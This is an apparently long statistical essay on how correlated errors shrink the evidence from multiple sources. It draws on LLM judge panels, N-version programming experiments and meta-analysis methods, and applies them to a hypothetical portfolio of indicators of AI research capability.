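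Kohli used the judges' error correlations to set their weights, much as in the best-weights formula, but this brought no reliable gain. On held-out items, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.1% for RewardBench but fell from 88.7% to 86.2% for AlphaNLI. If 1,000 known answers are too few to make such weights dependable, weights based on guessed correlations deserve little trust.

Kohli's results also allow a rough test of the discounted likelihood ratio. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time. If the three labels are equally likely beforehand and errors are split evenly between the two wrong ones, a vote has a likelihood ratio of 4.2 for its label against either alternative. Raising this to the power 2.18 gives a predicted accuracy of 92% for a unanimous panel (own arithmetic). The actual figure was 90.9%, whereas independence would imply more than 99.9%. This is encouraging for the rule,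 but it comes from one set of questions, on which the labels were not equally common.

Ghanem and Al-Bander based their β of 0.46 on this panel's rounded figure of two votes. β falls to 0.42 with the measured correlation of 0.391 and the same assumed miss probability, and rises to 0.49 with the judges' actual average error rate of 32% (own arithmetic).

### More prompts or more models

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a larger panel to check product descriptions for online shops. Each judge decided whether a text supported a claim such as "the colour is silver", contradicted it or did neither. The panel combined seven models with three prompts each, giving 21 configurations, and judged 12,726 products in four languages.

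The mean error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations supplied about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. A family here is one model run with different prompts. In Kohli's panel it was different models from one company, which may be why the difference between the two correlations was smaller there. Seven models with one prompt each would supply 2.3 effective votes, so the other 14 configurations added about 0.3 of a vote (own arithmetic).

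Accuracy followed the same pattern. Three configurations of one model had an average accuracy of 89.9% and an n_eff of 1.46, while three different models with one prompt each had an average accuracy of 91.8% and an n_eff of 1.79 (n_eff values are own arithmetic).

Unlike Kohli's panel, this one clearly beat its best member, scoring 95.2% against 92.1%. Its n_eff of 2.6 means that the 21 configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but that is still better than one. However, the reference labels favoured the panel. An AI system had generated each product text to fit a label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of products.

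An expert later checked 400 of these cases and overturned 12, none of them among the 100 on which all 21 configurations had agreed. Scaled up, this suggests that the majority made about 270 mistakes beyond the 630 that the study counted. The study may therefore have counted roughly three in ten of the majority's mistakes as correct answers (own arithmetic). Since many judges shared these mistakes, the true error correlation is probably higher than 0.36, and the true n_eff lower than 2.6.

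### Different targets give different effective sizes

An effective size is meaningful only for a stated purpose. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) calculated three effective sizes for the same panels. One panel of 32 models did the three language-inference tasks that Kohli had used, and a different panel of 32 judged whether online comments were toxic.

The first measure, Kohli's n_eff, uses yes-or-no errors. The second, distributional error, compares the share of judges choosing each label with the share of human annotators choosing it. Suppose that 60%, 30% and 10% of people choose three labels. If one randomly chosen person's label is used to estimate those shares, the expected squared error is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54. Averaging m people reduces it to 0.54 / m. A panel with shares of 90%, 10% and 0% would have a squared error of 0.14, about the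 same as expected from averaging 3.9 people (own arithmetic).

The third measure, spectral diversity, reflects the number of different directions in which the judges depart from the human labels. It converts a participation ratio, which Sha and Zhao applied to benchmark scores, into an equivalent number of human annotators.

| Task | Yes-or-no error | Distributional error | Spectral diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
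| MNLI | 1.97 | 2.30 | 4.24 |
| SNLI | 2.23 | 3.75 | 6.46 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.00 | 3.44 | 6.50 |
| Toxic comments | 1.68 | 1.49 | 2.84 |

Depending on the error measure, the panel was equivalent to either six people or two on SNLI, so an advocate and a critic could each quote the study correctly while giving different figures. Distributional error gives the higher figure on the first three tasks, but yes-or-no error does on the fourth.

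Spectral diversity is the least suitable of the three for discounting evidence, because it ignores how large the judges' errors are and whether they cancel in an average. Li and colleagues constructed a panel of four judges in which greater diversity came with a larger average error, even though all the judges were equally accurate individually and none of their errors correlated negatively. For the example portfolio, a measure based on yes-or-no errors is suitable if the indicators are used as alarms, and one based on squared errors is suitable if their readings are averaged.

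Distributional error also includes a bias that the panel has on every item, which Kish's formula leaves out. Li and colleagues attribute 11.3% of the squared error to this bias on MNLI, 4.8% on SNLI and 0.1% on AlphaNLI. The bias could be a much larger share for AI indicators, and an n_eff based on correlations across models would not reflect it.

The study also supports choosing indicators that make different errors. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two judges in each. In all eight cases, they found a panel with 25% to 56% more spectral diversity and accuracy 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points higher. They removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. They compared thousands of panels and measured the gains on the same items, so some of the gain could be luck. When they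 rechecked the result on the full language-inference collections, with six replacement judges, they again found gains in both diversity and accuracy.

### What an estimate for AI indicators needs

These studies needed many cases with known answers and a record of each judge's error on each case, but none needed a disaster that somebody had missed. Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 to 300 items.

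For AI indicators, a case might be an older model whose ability at one kind of research work is now known from thorough trials. An analyst would compare each indicator's reading at the time with the later finding, then correlate the indicators' errors across cases. To use the result in a likelihood ratio, the analyst would also have to separate the cases where the condition held from those where it did not. In Kohli's data, n_eff ranged from 1.85 to 2.40 depending on which of the three labels was correct, so a single correlation may not describe both misses and false alarms.

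Such cases are scarce. If two indicators' errors correlate at 0.39 across 30 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.66, assuming normal errors. Six indicators would count as 5.1 independent ones if every pair's correlation were at the low end of this interval, and as 1.4 if every pair's were at the high end (own arithmetic). Averaging over many pairs would narrow the range, but using models that are variants of each other would widen it.

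### Does a correlation from language tasks transfer?

An analyst without such data might borrow a correlation from the judge studies, but should not borrow their n_eff, which also depends on the size of the panel. For example, two effective votes from 32 judges imply a higher correlation than two from nine.

| Study and task | Sources | Error correlation | What six sources would count as (own arithmetic) |
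|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, language inference | 9 | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.3 to 2.0 |
| Kohli, comparing two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product descriptions | 21 | 0.36 | 2.1 |
| Li and colleagues, language inference | 32 | 0.43 to 0.49 (own arithmetic) | 1.9 to 1.7 |
| Li and colleagues, toxic comments | 32 | 0.58 (own arithmetic) | 1.5 |

With these correlations, six alarms would raise a 10% prior to between 37% and 57% (own arithmetic). The table matches the portfolio's 0.387 only by coincidence, since the portfolio's correlations are invented.

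The main argument for borrowing is that the correlation stays fairly high across tasks, prompts and panels. But these studies are partly redundant. Both Kohli and Li et al. drew 1,000 items per task from the same collection, with the same kind of sampling. All three studies tested language models, often from the same companies, and all gave them a short list of labels to choose from. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for open-ended work or code review, and that the interval around 2.18 covers only uncertainty about the items, not about the choice of judges.

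Survey statisticians are wary of borrowing a design effect even from another survey, though surveys resemble each other far more than judges resemble indicators. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in a chapter of a United Nations handbook, warn against automatically adopting one survey's design effect for another and recommend considering its components, such as clustering and unequal chances of selection. The planners of the European Social Survey had to do something similar because they wanted the same effective sample size in every country. For 19 of the 22 countries in the first round, they therefore had to predict the design effect before interviewing began.

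Judges and indicators differ most in their components. Judges' errors correlate because language models misread the same sentences in the same way. A coding benchmark and a developer's figure for AI-written code might both be wrong because the developer kept its best model secret, which has no parallel in a sentence-labelling task. The judge studies are therefore weak evidence about the portfolio's correlation of 0.2 between tests and self-reported figures, but they are more relevant to indicators that rely on AI graders. If two developers used different language models to rate how much of their research AI had led, a correlation of about 0.4 between the graders' errors would be a reasonable starting assumption. The correlation between the two published figures could be higher or lower, depending on what else the developers' methods had in common.

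## Why the same correlation can give different risks of joint failure

Even a perfectly measured error correlation does not determine how often all the indicators in a portfolio miss together, because a correlation describes only two indicators at a time.

Pairwise error correlations do not determine how often three indicators all miss together. Suppose that each indicator misses half the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0. If all three are independent, they miss together in 12.5% of cases. If the third misses exactly when the first two give the same signal, all three miss together in 25% of cases. If the third misses exactly when the first two differ, all three never miss together (own arithmetic).

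Real indicators are unlikely to follow such artificial rules. The difference more plausibly arises because some cases are harder to detect than others. The same correlation can come from a few cases that are impossible to detect or from many that are fairly hard to detect.

### The difficulty function

Software engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs for the same task and the system uses the majority result. The method is most promising if the programs fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why they usually don't, even if the teams never communicate.

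Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Later work calls θ the difficulty function. Two programs chosen independently both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

probability that both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the risk of joint failure under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini illustrate this with five invented inputs in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001).

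| Input | How often it occurs | Difficulty θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two such programs both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If the first program fails, the input is probably number 3 or 4, so the second has a 64% chance of failing (own arithmetic).

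For AI indicators, an "input" is a case in which the condition holds, such as a particular model that can carry out research projects alone. The input's difficulty is the probability that an indicator misses it. A model whose developer publishes its research achievements might be easy to detect, while most tests might miss a model that excels at long, messy projects but is mediocre at short tasks. Several tests could therefore miss the same model even if they share no questions, software or staff.

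Failures can be dependent even when average difficulty is low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each remaining input causes at most 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would reduce the failure probability by more than five orders of magnitude, but here it reduces it by only about two. Bringing the failure probability below one in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five under independence.

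The difficulty function also shows what a correlation leaves out. If every indicator is equally likely to miss a given case, and the indicators miss independently once the case is fixed, then

ρ = Var(θ) / [E[θ](1 − E[θ])]

joint miss of n indicators = E[θⁿ]

The correlation depends only on the averages of θ and θ². The probability that all six indicators miss depends on the average of θ⁶, and the hardest cases contribute most to that average.

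*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) contrasts the extremes using a similar model that Hughes developed for hardware. If one environment in ten makes every pump fail and the others make none fail, two pumps fail together 10% of the time, so the second pump adds no protection. If each pump instead has a 10% chance of failing in every environment, both fail only 1% of the time. The common-shock model lies between these extremes, because θ is 1 when the shock strikes, which happens with probability γ, and q otherwise.

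### Choosing methods with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller extended their model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function. For one program from method A and one from method B,

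probability that both fail = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then does better than two independent programs.

Suppose capable AI models come in two equally common kinds. Tests miss 5% of the first kind and 35% of the second, while self-reported figures miss 35% of the first and 5% of the second. Each indicator therefore misses 20% of capable models overall. Two tests both miss 6.25% of these models, but a test and a self-reported figure both miss only 1.75%, less than the 4% expected under independence (own arithmetic).

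Mixing the methods has an advantage even without a negative covariance. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, θ_Aθ_B is never larger than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². A mixed pair's risk of joint failure is therefore no higher than the average of the risks for an A pair and a B pair, though it can still be higher than the risk for the better of those pairs. If method A always misses 5% of cases and method B always misses 50%, two A indicators both miss 0.25% of the time, while both indicators in a mixed pair miss 2.5% of the time (own arithmetic). Adding an unusual indicator that rarely works may therefore give less protection than adding another ordinary one.

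Littlewood thinks a negative covariance is possible but probably not the usual outcome. The example portfolio likewise assumes a positive correlation between its tests and self-reported figures.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson report the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students (nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine) the same specification for an anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult books and mathematicians but not discuss the project with each other.

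Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million more tests. For each test, they compared every program's 241 results with those of an additional program that had already undergone several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or in just under 1% of tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 127 such tests (own arithmetic). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 they needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

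Some of the faults show how programs written separately can fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points form a straight line. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Programs from both universities had common faults, so a programmer's location did not reliably predict which programs would fail together.

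When failures are rare, even a tiny correlation can account for most of the joint failures. Averaged over all pairs, two programs failed together in 13 tests per million, compared with the 0.5 per million obtained by squaring the average failure rate. The resulting correlation is only 0.018, yet a program's chance of failing rose from an average of 0.07% to 1.8% when another program had failed (own arithmetic).

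Using several programs still helped. An average single program failed in 702 tests per million. If three randomly chosen programs had decided by majority vote, at least two would have been wrong in 37 tests per million, compared with about one per million if they had failed independently (own arithmetic). But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The difficulty function averages over programs that somebody might have written, and a particular set may do much better or worse. The same applies to a particular portfolio of indicators.

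Knight and Leveson anticipated several objections. They answered the complaint that students are not professionals by pointing out that the participants were graduate students or high-achieving seniors, and that the version by the programmer with the most real-time experience shared several faults with others. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, but the cost of duplication would probably restrict N-version programming to small, critical parts of a system anyway. A million tests, each representing an unusual radar event, could correspond to about 20 years of use.

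Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson complained that these critics had described their work inaccurately, and stressed that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. Their original paper had concluded that calculations based on independence may overstate reliability. It had not claimed that N-version programming never works, and it left open whether the result would hold for other applications.

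A fairer criticism is that the experiment did little to force diversity. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process that explicitly requires diversity and also isolates the teams. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately but used the same programming language and chose their own methods. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for Eckhardt and Lee's account of natural diversity than against Littlewood and Miller's proposal to impose different methods.

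Estimating a difficulty function requires many versions of a program, so it used to be impractical outside experiments. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper that people have begun to experiment with many versions of one specification. Panels of AI judges provide similar data.

### Two models tested on nine judges

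Kohli's panel of nine judges, whose errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, can be used to test two patterns of difficulty. The judges' average error rate on the 1,000 sentence pairs was about 0.325. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. On 22 of those 51, they split between the two wrong labels (own arithmetic). A yes-or-no indicator can miss in only one way, so the relevant count is all 51.

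For the common-shock model, the conversion from correlation to beta factor gives

β = 0.391 / [1 − 0.325 × (1 − 0.391)] = 0.487

γ = 0.487 × 0.325 = 0.158

q = (0.325 − 0.158) / (1 − 0.158) = 0.198

All nine judges are then wrong with probability 0.158 + 0.842 × 0.198⁹ ≈ 15.8%, and all nine are right with probability 0.842 × 0.802⁹ ≈ 11.6% (own arithmetic).

The beta-binomial model lets difficulty vary smoothly between 0 and 1. It assumes that θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that has nothing to do with the beta factor. Two parameters set its shape:

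a = p(1 − ρ) / ρ = 0.506

b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ) / ρ = 1.051

Here p is the average error rate. The probability that all n judges are wrong is

[a / (a + b)] × [(a + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(a + n − 1) / (a + b + n − 1)]

Each factor is the probability that the next judge is wrong given that all the previous ones were. For Kohli's panel, the factors start at 0.32, 0.59 and 0.70 and reach 0.89 for the ninth judge. Their product, the probability that all nine are wrong, is 4.7%. Replacing a with b in the numerators gives 28.8% for the probability that all nine are right (own arithmetic).

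| Own arithmetic, except the first column | Observed | Independence | Common-shock | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine wrong | 5.1% | 0.004% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| All nine right | 29.0% | 2.9% | 11.6% | 28.8% |
| At least five wrong | At least 28.0% | 13% | 17% | 29% |

The last observed figure comes from the panel's majority vote, which was wrong on 28.0% of items. The vote can be wrong only if at least five judges are wrong, but it can still be right when five are wrong, because they may choose different labels.

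The beta-binomial model fits much better than the common-shock model. Both use the same average error rate and correlation, so both give a probability of 0.59 that a second judge is wrong if the first is. They differ in the probability that a third judge is wrong when the first two are. Under the common-shock model, two errors are strong evidence of a shock, so this probability rises to 0.86. It rises less under the beta-binomial model, where two errors suggest only that the item is fairly hard.

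The 51 items also limit the beta factor directly. A shock that made every judge wrong can have occurred on at most 5.1% of items, so β is at most about 0.16 for this panel, compared with the 0.49 that the correlation implied (own arithmetic). Most of the correlation must come from items that mislead some judges but not others.

One dataset is not enough to decide which model suits AI indicators. Kohli chose sentence pairs with low, medium and high levels of human disagreement, so difficulty was likely to vary fairly smoothly. Both calculations treat the judges as interchangeable, although their error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. The data also include nothing like a developer's secrecy.

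### What this means for any-one and majority rules

The example portfolio has six indicators, each with a miss probability of 0.2, and a mean error correlation of 0.39. As before, the calculation assumes that misses correlate as strongly as the underlying errors. The table also applies this correlation to false alarms, each of which has a probability of 0.27.

| Own arithmetic | Independence | Common-shock | Beta-binomial |
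|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one rule misses the condition | 0.006% | 8.8% | 3.0% |
| Majority rule misses the condition | 9.9% | 11% | 20% |
| Any-one rule gives a false alarm | 84% | 70% | 58% |
| Majority rule gives a false alarm | 4.7% | 13% | 19% |

Under either dependent model, the any-one rule is hundreds of times more likely to miss the condition than it would be if the indicators were independent. Switching from the model with sudden shocks to the one with smoothly varying difficulty cuts the any-one rule's miss probability by about two thirds but nearly doubles the majority rule's.

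This happens because the common-shock model concentrates misses in a few cases where all six indicators miss together. In the remaining cases, each indicator misses only 12% of the time, so a majority usually sounds. The any-one rule detects cases in which exactly three, four or five indicators miss, but the majority rule does not. These make up 2.5% of cases under the common-shock model and 17% under the beta-binomial (own arithmetic). Under the beta-binomial, where difficulty varies smoothly, waiting for a majority of six indicators protects no better against a miss than watching a single indicator.

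The common-shock model is therefore a cautious choice for the any-one rule but not for the majority rule. For interchangeable indicators that miss independently once the case is fixed, the same miss probability and correlation can give a joint miss probability anywhere from 0.7% to 8.8%, depending on how difficulty varies across cases. The lowest value occurs if every indicator catches the condition in 61% of cases and each misses it in about half of the rest. The majority rule would then miss the condition 26% of the time (own arithmetic). The earlier version of the portfolio with separate shocks for tests and self-reported figures has a joint miss probability of 5.5%, which is also within this range.

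The models also differ in how much adding similar indicators helps. Doubling the portfolio to 12 indicators at the same correlation lowers the joint miss probability from 3.0% to 1.3% under the beta-binomial model but leaves it at 8.8% under the common-shock model. Even under the beta-binomial model, where difficulty varies smoothly, adding indicators helps the majority rule less. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding software versions makes a majority vote more reliable only on inputs where fewer than half of all versions fail. Under the beta-binomial model, more than half of all similar indicators would miss about 15% of cases, so the majority rule would keep missing roughly that share however many were added (own arithmetic).

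AI indicators may well face both kinds of dependence. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a developer's secrecy makes all six indicators miss, that difficulty otherwise varies smoothly, and that the overall miss probability and correlation are unchanged. The probability that all six miss is then 3.8%, and adding more indicators that depend on the same developer cannot bring it below 2% (own arithmetic).

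## Combining dependent estimates in meta-analysis

Some AI indicators estimate a number instead of giving an alarm. For example, several organizations have estimated how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling, but many of them used the same data, so their estimates are not independent. Researchers in medicine, psychology and education face the same problem when they conduct a meta-analysis, which combines estimates from several studies into one average and examines how much the studies differ.

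In Tipton's *Meta-Analysis*, a set of workshop slides, the minimum input is a list of estimates and a measure of each one's precision. The usual measure is the standard error, which is the standard deviation an estimate would show if researchers repeated the study many times. If study i reports an estimate Tᵢ with standard error sᵢ, and the true values vary between studies with variance τ², then

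wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

pooled estimate = Σ wᵢTᵢ / Σ wᵢ

standard error of the pooled estimate = 1 / √(Σ wᵢ)

Meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise studies, and every added estimate reduces the standard error of the pooled result. This is correct only if the estimates' errors are independent. Suppose one painkiller trial reports its patients' pain after one, two and three months, another trial reports only one result, and all four results are equally precise. Counting them as four studies gives the first trial three quarters of the weight. If that trial recruited unusually hardy patients, all three of its results will be wrong in the same direction, and the pooled standard error will be too small.

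*Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates* (Hedges, 2010) explains that each estimate is a true value plus an error, and that either part may be correlated across estimates. Errors are correlated when results come from the same patients. Correlation between true values can arise when, for instance, one laboratory's procedure makes a treatment work unusually well in all its experiments. Estimates of AI progress can have both problems, because two analyses of the same tasks share errors, and two sets of programming tasks may have similar growth rates because both involve programming.

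### Six estimates with an unknown correlation

Suppose each indicator in the example portfolio estimates how much AI progress has sped up, on a scale where 0 means no change. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.30, and their average is 0.50. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.12. With the portfolio's mean error correlation of 0.39, the formula for correlated averages gives a standard error of 0.21.

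| Error correlation (own arithmetic) | Standard error of the average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.26 to 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | −0.04 to 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | −0.06 to 1.06 |

This table is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats a calculation over a range of assumed values. The interval for the speed-up excludes zero only if the correlation is below about 0.67 (own arithmetic). An analyst who reported only the first row would hide the most important assumption, the correlation.

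### Averaging, known covariances and three-level models

A simple remedy is to average the results within each study, so that each study contributes one estimate. Borenstein and colleagues describe this approach in their textbook *Introduction to Meta-Analysis*. If a study reports m results with standard errors s₁ to sₘ, and results i and j have error correlation rᵢⱼ, their average has variance

V = (1 / m²) × [Σ sᵢ² + Σ rᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ]

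where the second sum covers every pair of different results in both orders. Studies rarely report the correlations, so the analyst usually has to assume them. Assuming a correlation of 1 is cautious for an average but not for a difference. If two estimates each have a standard error of 0.30, their difference has a standard error of 0.42 when they are independent and only 0.19 when they correlate at 0.8 (own arithmetic). Someone who asks whether coding ability is growing faster than mathematical ability could therefore overstate the evidence by assuming too high a correlation.

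Averaging also discards information about how results within a study differ. A multivariate meta-analysis keeps every result and uses a matrix Σⱼ of the variances and covariances for study j. If **T**ⱼ is the column of that study's results and **1** is a column of ones, then

pooled estimate = Σ **1**ᵀΣⱼ⁻¹**T**ⱼ / Σ **1**ᵀΣⱼ⁻¹**1**

where the sums run over studies. These are the best weights from the discussion of effective sample size, applied to several studies at once.

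Analysts can sometimes calculate the covariances between estimates, as when several treatments share a control group (Gleser and Olkin, cited in Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2021, *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation*). Suppose researchers compare each of two AI systems' average scores with that of the same group of programmers. Any error in the programmers' average affects both comparisons. If all three groups of scores are equally large and equally variable, the errors in the two comparisons correlate at 0.5. Testing four times as many programmers would lower the correlation to 0.2 (own arithmetic).

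If the covariances are unknown but studies fall into natural groups, a three-level model can estimate some of the dependence from the data. For result i from laboratory j,

Tᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, uⱼ is a difference shared by all of the laboratory's results, vᵢⱼ is a further difference specific to one result, and eᵢⱼ is its random error. If the three have variances τ², ω² and s², the average of k results from one laboratory has variance

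τ² + (ω² + s²) / k

With τ² = 0.04, ω² = 0.02 and s² = 0.09, the average of six results from one laboratory has a variance of 0.058, and adding more results from that laboratory could never bring it below 0.04 (own arithmetic). The model estimates τ² from how much laboratories differ, so it needs results from several of them. It also assumes that the random errors are independent, which is wrong if a laboratory measured the same patients or AI models more than once.

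### Robust variance estimation step by step

Hedges, Tipton and Johnson introduced robust variance estimation in 2010 for meta-analyses with unknown covariances between estimates. The analyst only has to group estimates that may share errors into clusters and assume that different clusters are independent. *robumeta* (Fisher and Tipton, 2015) describes software for the method and gives its general formulas.

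1. Choose a weight wⱼ for each estimate in cluster j. Under the "correlated effects" scheme, wⱼ = 1 / [kⱼ(v̄ⱼ + τ²)], where kⱼ is the number of estimates in the cluster and v̄ⱼ is their average error variance. Dividing by kⱼ prevents a study from gaining weight by reporting more results.
2. Calculate the weighted average b of all the estimates.
3. Subtract b from each estimate to get its residual, then add up the residuals within each cluster to get Eⱼ.
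4. Calculate the variance of b as Σ wⱼ²Eⱼ² / (Σ wⱼkⱼ)².

The method accounts for dependence by adding the residuals in each cluster before squaring them. If two results in a cluster are both 0.2 too high, the squared sum is 0.4², or 0.16, whereas squaring them separately would give 0.08. If one is 0.2 too high and the other 0.2 too low, the squared sum is 0. The estimated variance therefore rises when errors reinforce each other and falls when they cancel, and the analyst doesn't have to specify a correlation.

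The weights depend on an assumed "working" correlation, because the estimate of τ² uses one. If the assumed value is wrong, b varies more than necessary, but step 4 still estimates the variance of b under those weights.

Fisher and Tipton illustrate this with 32 estimates from nine studies of whether measures of bias predict discrimination. As they varied the working correlation from 0 to 1, the average stayed at 0.277 and its standard error at 0.181. In the example with six indicators, the same change would raise the standard error from 0.12 to 0.30. The standard error for the nine studies already reflected the effect of correlation, because robust estimation uses the differences between studies. The six indicators form a single cluster, so they allow no such comparison.

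### Why a few clusters are not enough

Each cluster's residuals give only a very rough estimate of its variance. The method works because the errors in these estimates average out over many clusters. Fisher and Tipton report that, in simulations of the original method, confidence intervals for an average were adequate with as few as 10 studies, but those for the effect of a predictor needed more than 40.

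With few clusters, the standard error also tends to be too small, because b is fitted to the same estimates used to compute the residuals. With one cluster, the residuals add up to zero, so the estimated variance is zero however uncertain b is. With m equally weighted and equally precise clusters, the uncorrected variance averages (m − 1) / m of the true value, or half of it with two clusters (own arithmetic).

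*Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (2015) addresses this problem. The adjustment enlarges the residuals to offset their shrinkage. In the simple case of m equal clusters, it multiplies each cluster's sum of residuals by √[m / (m − 1)]. A further adjustment widens the confidence interval according to the degrees of freedom, which measure how much independent information supports the variance estimate:

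degrees of freedom = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs come from a matrix that describes how the clusters contribute to the variance estimate. The formula has the same form as the participation ratio, so its value is small when a few clusters dominate. For m equal clusters, the value is m − 1.

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple comes from the t-distribution and is 2.3 with eight degrees of freedom, 2.8 with four, 4.3 with two and 12.7 with one. Fisher and Tipton's software displays a warning not to trust results with fewer than four degrees of freedom, because the approximation behind the formula may fail.

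The number of clusters alone does not guarantee enough degrees of freedom. In another of Fisher and Tipton's examples, 68 simulated estimates come from 15 treatment centres, but the effect of follow-up time within centres has only 1.3 degrees of freedom because follow-up times are distributed so unevenly. An analyst comparing test-based with self-reported AI indicators could have the same problem if nearly all the self-reported ones came from one developer.

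### Better working models

The original method offered a choice between two working models, one with correlated errors within a study and one in which only the true values were related. Pustejovsky and Tipton combine them in a correlated-and-hierarchical-effects model. It has the same equation as the three-level model, but lets any two errors within a study correlate at ρ. The analyst fits this model, then uses robust standard errors in case its assumptions are wrong.

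The combined model was tested on 1,198 estimates from 117 trials of brief alcohol interventions for young people. For comparisons between effects on different measures of drinking, its standard errors were 14% to 43% smaller than those of the older correlated-effects model. In simulations, it reduced the typical error of such comparisons by 10% to 50% when its assumptions were correct or only slightly wrong. It made little difference for features that varied only between studies. The coverage of confidence intervals stayed close to the intended level even when the working model was far from the truth, but the simulations only included meta-analyses of 30 or 60 studies.

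The average is much less sensitive to ρ than the model's account of where the variation comes from. If two results in a study have total covariance c and error variance s², then

τ² = c − ρs²

With c = 0.08 and s² = 0.09, the between-study variance is 0.08 if ρ is assumed to be 0, but 0.008 if ρ is assumed to be 0.8 (own arithmetic). Benchmark scores have the same identification problem, because the data determine the total covariance but not how much of it is shared error. In the alcohol data, the estimated variances changed substantially with the assumed ρ, particularly above 0.8, and Pustejovsky and Tipton declined to conclude whether effects varied more within or between studies.

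Pustejovsky and Tipton's variants suit several features of AI estimates. One adds a level, so that analyses can be grouped by dataset and datasets by organization. Another lets errors correlate less as measurements get further apart in time. A third uses calculated covariances where they exist and assumed ones elsewhere. Pustejovsky and Tipton recommend choosing a model based on the structure of the data before seeing how the choice changes the answer, to discourage analysts from trying models until they like the result.

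### Which data support the doubling times?

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks to measure METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The time horizon of leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% interval: 166 to 240 days).

In a January update, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. The 155 tasks it kept, 53 of them revised, make up 68% of the new suite (own arithmetic). The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with either suite, partly because both trends used the same old estimates for models released before 2023, which METR had not retested.

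The other figures do not all come from new tests. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months for AISI's own set of cybersecurity tasks. It also gives 4.2 months for software tasks, but that figure comes from AISI's analysis of METR's results. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months. Both of these figures appear to be based on METR's horizons rather than on separate tests.

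The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to cybersecurity with the help of ten professional experts. The firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Period | Source of the test results |
|---|---|---|---|
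| Kwa and colleagues | 207 days | 2019 to 2025 | METR |
| METR, January | 196 days | From 2019 | METR |
| METR, January | 131 days | From 2023 | METR |
| METR, January | 89 days | From 2024 | METR |
| AISI, software tasks | 4.2 months | From late 2024 | METR |
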